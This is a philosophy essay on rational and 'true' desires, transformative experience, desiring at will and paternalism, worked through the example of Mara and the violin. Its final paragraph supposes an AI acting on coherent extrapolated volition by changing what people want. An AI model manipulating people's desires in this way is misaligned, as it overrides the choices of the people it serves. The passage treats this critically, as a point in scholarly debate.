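Kusser and Spohn doubt that anyone could use equation (3) to decide what to pursue. Mara, for example, would have to fill in her chance of enjoying the violin at each strength of desire, solve the equation, and then want to play as much as the highest solution requires. But people seldom know these probabilities, and they can't simply decide how much to want something.

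### Not knowing how satisfying something would be

Kusser and Spohn say they haven't the slightest idea how satisfying it would be to be a free climber. They find it even harder to say how satisfying it would be for someone who really wanted to be one. They think we can answer such questions only about satisfactions we have already experienced and desires we have already pursued, and that any other probabilities would be "artificial guesswork".

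In the threshold case, suppose Mara knows that a half-hearted player has a 0.2 chance of enjoying the violin and that a keen player's chance is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8. Playing is then worth between 2 and 7 to a keen player. If the keen player's chance is below 0.4, no keen equilibrium exists and Mara's true desire has strength 1. If it is 0.4 or more, her true desire could have any strength from 3 to 7. She can rule out strengths between 1 and 3, but that doesn't help her much.

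She can make some decisions without knowing a keen player's chance. She should play if her only alternative is an evening class worth 0.5 to her, and shouldn't if the alternative is worth 8. Her ignorance matters when the alternative is worth something in between, such as painting, which is worth 4.

L. A. Paul makes a more radical argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014). To choose rationally in the usual way, a person has to assign a value to each possible outcome. If she is deciding whether to have a child, much of that value depends on what being a parent would be like for her. She can't know this until she is a parent, just as someone who has never eaten a durian can't learn its taste from a description, so she can't assign the value. Having a child may also change what she cares about most, so she would be judging her future by preferences she may not keep.

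Paul also asks you to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and love it, but they tell you that a human can't understand what it is like. You can't easily tell how much weight to give their enthusiasm, since becoming vampires may have changed what they enjoy. Paul suggests that in such cases you can choose by asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become.

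In *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew replies that a person can treat ignorance of her own future values like any other uncertainty. She lists the values an outcome might have for her, gives each a probability based on her evidence, and takes the average. If Mara thinks that every chance between 0.3 and 0.8 is equally likely, her average is 0.55. Playing is then worth −1 + 10 × 0.55 = 4.5 to her if she is keen, and 4.5 is an equilibrium because it is above the threshold. She can therefore rationally want to play with strength 4.5, although her true desire may be quite different.

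Mara is averaging over a fact about keen players that doesn't depend on how much she wants to play, whereas Ruth averaged over how much she might want the bakery.

Paul objects that someone who uses statistics to decide whether to become a parent lets other people's experience replace her own view of her future. That may be a reason to dislike the method, but it doesn't show that the method is irrational. Equation (3) also requires less knowledge than Paul does, because it uses Mara's chance of being satisfied, which she could estimate well without knowing how playing feels.

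Other people's reports can be useful for such estimates. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues asked 25 women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. The women who saw the other woman's rating made errors 49% smaller. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, had a similar result. The participants still believed that information about the event itself would give better predictions.

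But a five-minute date is unlikely to change what anyone cares about, and the rating did not include how much the other woman had wanted to meet the man. Mara needs reports from people who were as keen on the violin as she might become, including those who gave up. Suppose six out of ten keen beginners enjoyed playing and continued, and the other four stopped. If she asked only current players, she would estimate her chance of enjoying it and continuing as 1 instead of 0.6.

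Kusser and Spohn therefore go too far in limiting our knowledge to what we have already felt and wanted. Mara can get a rough probability from other people. That is enough for a rational desire, but often not enough to identify her true desire, especially when the possible values lie on both sides of 0.4.

### Deciding to want something

Suppose Mara did know all the probabilities, and her true desire had strength 7 while her actual desire had strength 1. Kusser and Spohn say that it is unclear how people form their basic aims, and that the idea of adopting a desire by sheer will seems strange.

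The philosopher Elijah Millgram argues in a paper in *Preferences*, edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), that people can't normally come to want something just by deciding to, and that this is a matter of principle, not just an accident of human psychology.

Shemmer (2005), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, explains Millgram's argument that desires, like beliefs, need support. A belief can support further beliefs only if it has some support of its own, which ultimately comes from facts about the world. Millgram thinks desires get their support from feelings of pleasure, our best guide to what is desirable. If desires needed no support, we could rationally want whatever we liked whenever we liked, and Millgram thinks we plainly can't.

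Millgram sets aside practical obstacles by imagining a pill that is supposed to make a person want something. If she thinks it would be crazy to act on the resulting urge, she won't treat it as a reason to do anything, so Millgram concludes that it isn't really a desire. Shemmer replies that this would show only that the pill hadn't worked, because a pill that produced a real desire would also give her a reason to act. People happily act on desires for expensive gadgets, even ones they would consider worthless if they didn't want them.

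Sydney Shoemaker gives a different reply. If a person could change at will whether she liked the taste of broccoli, she could also change at will whether she wanted to eat it. Shoemaker concludes that if we can't desire at will, this is just a fact about what people happen to be able to do. Shemmer considers the example misleading, because someone who wants broccoli for its taste wants it partly as a means to something else, and the question is whether a person can change at will what she wants for its own sake.

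Mara's desire to play the violin does not fit neatly on either side of this debate. A liking for broccoli would come before the desire for it, but the desire to play the violin has to come before the liking, because only a keen player has a good chance of enjoying it. If a pill raised Mara's desire from 1 to 7, she would have no reason to think it crazy to act on her new desire, since playing would then be worth 7 to her. If the pill raised her desire only to 2, playing would still be worth 1, so her new desire would be too strong.

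Millgram's argument therefore gives Kusser and Spohn only limited help. It counts against adopting a desire that nothing would support, but a desire in equilibrium would have support as soon as Mara had it, even if that support came too late to be her reason for acquiring it.

None of this shows that she can change her desires without a pill. In *Desiring at will and humeanism in practical reason* (2004), Shemmer argues that philosophers widely assume we have no direct control over our desires but have little evidence for this. That may be right, but few people can quickly make themselves long to play the violin just by trying.

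Wanting to be keen isn't enough either. *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* (Dietz 2021) discusses someone whose only basic desire is to have friends while wanting to have friends. She wants to have friends only because that is part of the combination she desires, not for its own sake. Similarly, a half-hearted Mara could envy keen violinists and wish she were one of them without wanting to play any more than before.

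She can still become keen indirectly, for example by going to concerts, sharing a flat with a cellist, or finding a teacher whose pupils tend to become keen. Suppose a term with such a teacher costs her 2 in money and trouble and has a 0.5 chance of making her keen. Playing would be worth, on average, 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. Subtracting the cost leaves 2, which is better than the 1 she would get by playing half-heartedly without the teacher. She can decide whether to book lessons without being able to desire at will.

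### Criteria and decision procedures

Kusser and Spohn say that equation (3) offers no practical help, but perhaps some insight into what we are looking for. Both can be true because an equation can state what makes an answer correct (a criterion) without giving a method for finding it (a decision procedure).

Suppose you have to guess how many sweets are in a sealed jar. The correct answer is the number of sweets in the jar, but you can't use that as a method. You might count the sweets in one layer and multiply by the number of layers. The criterion for a correct answer is still useful because you can use it to understand what you are estimating and why this method will fail if something other than sweets is hidden in the middle.

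Moral philosophers often use this distinction to defend consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Someone who tried to work out the consequences of everything she did might do less good than someone who was simply kind. As Dietz notes, some philosophers reply that a theory can be correct even if trying to follow it would be a bad idea.

Dietz is less forgiving. He thinks that, other things being equal, we should reject a theory of what is desirable if believing it would largely keep rational people from getting the things it counts as desirable, because we want such theories to help us live well.

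Dietz applies this requirement to hedonism about value, the view that pleasure is the only thing desirable for its own sake. He argues that it is irrational to want something for its own sake while believing it isn't desirable in that way. Rational people who accepted hedonism would therefore want only pleasure for its own sake. But if Butler was right that pleasure comes from getting other things we want, they would get very little of it.

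Dietz's requirement has limits. A theory may be so much better than its rivals in other ways that we should accept it even if it fails the requirement. People's tendency to apply a theory badly also doesn't count against it, and neither would an evil demon punishing them for believing it.

The equilibrium definition seems to pass this test. Mara doesn't know how likely she is to enjoy the violin, but rejecting the definition wouldn't help her find out. Accepting it doesn't require her to want only satisfaction. It also doesn't require her to keep checking whether she is happy, though she would do badly if she took it as a reason to do so.

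The definition resembles a change that Dietz recommends to hedonists. They could hold that hiking is good for a hiker because she takes pleasure in it, rather than that her pleasure is itself what is good for her. She could then want to hike for its own sake, but she would lose this desire if she came to believe that hiking didn't please her. This is very close to what Kusser and Spohn mean by a controlled desire. Satisfaction determines which desires she can rationally keep, but she doesn't have to think about it while she hikes.

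Shemmer raises a different problem in discussing Railton's ideal advisor. Shemmer thinks the advisor must be able to justify any advice to the person, or at least to someone she has good reason to trust. This is easy if the person is about to drink petrol that she thinks is gin, since somebody could check what is in the glass. But if she has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and the advisor prefers vanilla, Shemmer thinks the advisor's preference gives her no reason to want vanilla.

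Shemmer's most awkward example is a man in the mood for an action film who goes to the latest Bond film and hates every minute. It is a good action film, but watching it makes him wish for something subtler. If he had wanted to see a drama and gone to one, he would have had a great time. Most people would say the drama would have been better for him. But no information available beforehand would have given him a reason to change his mind, so an advisor couldn't reasonably have wanted him to want the drama. Shemmer concludes that we have to give up either this kind of theory or our intuitions about such cases.

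The equilibrium definition matches the intuition. Suppose the man has a 0.9 chance of enjoying a drama if he badly wants to see one, and a 0.1 chance of enjoying the Bond film however much he wants to see it. If satisfaction is worth 10 and neither film takes any effort, his true desire for the drama has strength 9 and his true desire for the Bond film has strength 1. These strengths are the same whether or not anyone could have persuaded him of this at the box office.

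Shemmer rejects the reply that the advisor could just tell the person which ice cream she would enjoy more, because the theory is supposed to explain pleasure and well-being in terms of desires and so can't take pleasure for granted. Kusser and Spohn avoid this problem because they don't define satisfaction in terms of desires. For them, "You would enjoy vanilla more" is information about how to get something she wants.

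Shemmer also objects that nobody can verify that two people's delights feel the same, even if one of them is an advisor who shares the other's past. This is less of a problem for someone who needs only probabilities rather than certainty. If a person has usually enjoyed what a friend recommends, he has some reason to trust the friend's next recommendation.

So an unusable criterion isn't necessarily wrong. But if nobody could ever get any evidence about whether a desire met it, we might fairly wonder why we should care about it. With Equation (3), people can get some evidence, because they do find out whether things satisfy them. Mara can use this evidence in several ways.

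### What a person can still do with it

The definition can help people criticise one another's desires without preaching. Suppose a friend had reminded Ruth, before she left the insurance office, that she was miserable the summer she ran the office canteen. The friend would have been appealing to Ruth's own wish to be content, and Ruth could have answered that she hadn't wanted to run a canteen but did want to run a bakery. They could then have argued about whether wanting the work would make enough difference to how content she was, which is the right thing to argue about. If the friend had instead said that baking was beneath her, Ruth could have replied that she didn't care.

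A person can also notice that a desire is out of equilibrium without knowing any numbers, by finding that something satisfies her much more, or much less, than her desire for it warrants. This isn't always obvious to her. Millgram points out that pleasure, unlike a sensation, can go unnoticed until later or until someone else mentions it, just as a depressed person may not realise that he is depressed. For example, Mara may come home from orchestra practice singing, and her flatmate may notice before she does.

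However, correcting the mismatch can lead Mara to the wrong equilibrium. In the original threshold case, if she wants to play with strength 2, it seems sensible for her to want it less. She may then never learn what playing would have been worth to her if she had wanted it a little more.

Small trials can help with this. Millgram thinks we learn what to want from experience, much as we learn general facts from particular cases. Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, gives the example of someone who has found many pints of Guinness worth drinking and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. According to Millgram, we need such learning because new situations often make our existing desires obsolete.

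Buckareff wonders whether this is a separate kind of reasoning. Perhaps the drinker just predicts that he will enjoy another pint, and already wants a drink he will enjoy. Millgram replies that people entering a new area of life often have no existing desire that matches what they learn there. This dispute matters little for Mara. She already wants satisfaction, so learning that playing brings it gives her a reason to want to play.

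The circle creates a more serious difficulty. If Mara took a few lessons half-heartedly, she would learn what the violin is worth to a half-hearted player, and she might mistake this for what it is worth to anyone. So a useful trial has to give her a chance to become keen.

Suppose that a year with a good teacher would make her keen, and that by the end of it she would know a keen player's real chance of enjoyment. At present she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that this chance is 0.8, and a 0.7 probability that it is 0.3. Her average is therefore 0.45, so the year is worth −1 + 10 × 0.45 = 3.5 to her, while a year of painting is worth 4. Considered one year at a time, painting is better. But if she has four years to fill, and can switch to painting after the first, the totals are:

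- Painting for four years: 4 × 4 = 16
- Trying the violin, then choosing: 3.5 + 0.3 × (3 × 7) + 0.7 × (3 × 4) = 18.2

She should try the violin, even though she will probably give it up. Similarly, Ruth could have run someone else's bakery for a few months before she resigned.

### Acting on another person's true desires

If people have trouble working out their own true desires, someone else might try to do it for them. *Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) tested how people behave when they can impose an option on someone who may not be fully informed.

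In these experiments, each participant could let another person, the chooser, decide between a sure sum and a lottery, or impose either option on him. Participants knew that the relevant probability in the lottery was 0.2, but the chooser might not. In the first experiment, with data from 300 students, participants intervened less often when the chooser had seen more sample draws from the lottery. In the second, with 600 participants, 22% intervened when the chooser knew nothing about the probability, compared with about 8% when he knew it exactly.

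Grossmann also included a chooser who didn't know the probability, but whose fully informed preference the participants did know. Participants who intervened were about 25 percentage points more likely to impose the sure sum if the chooser would have preferred it. When the participant and the chooser both preferred the sure sum, interveners imposed it in 79.6% of cases. But when both preferred the lottery, interveners imposed it in only 52.2%. Nearly half of the interveners in this second group therefore gave the chooser an option that neither of them preferred, presumably because it felt safer to impose.

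In another part of the experiment, participants could decide whether to inform a chooser, and some could also impose an option on him. Most were willing to inform him, but those who kept him ignorant were more likely to intervene. Grossmann estimates that about 3.3% of participants withheld information to give themselves a justification for intervening.

These were small and unusually easy decisions about money. Unlike with the violin, the participants knew for certain what the chooser would have wanted and wanting the lottery more wouldn't have changed its odds.

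Suppose Mara's aunt knows that Mara's true desire to play the violin has strength 7 and her true desire to paint has strength 4. The aunt cancels Mara's painting class and signs her up for violin lessons. But Mara is half-hearted about playing, so it is worth only 1 to her. The aunt has acted on Mara's true desires and made her worse off, because playing would be worth 7 only if Mara wanted it that much. To benefit Mara, the aunt would also have to make her keen to play. That would interfere with Mara far more than choosing a class for her does, and compulsory lessons are a poor way to make someone keen.

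Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would give a similar task to a machine. The machine might estimate Mara's chances of enjoying the violin far more accurately than she or her aunt could, but it would have to choose between giving people things they don't yet want enough to enjoy and changing what they want. If it could change their desires, their later satisfaction would be weak evidence that it had chosen well, since it might have made them just as satisfied with something else. It would interfere less if it told Mara how often keen players enjoy the violin and let her decide whether to look for a teacher.
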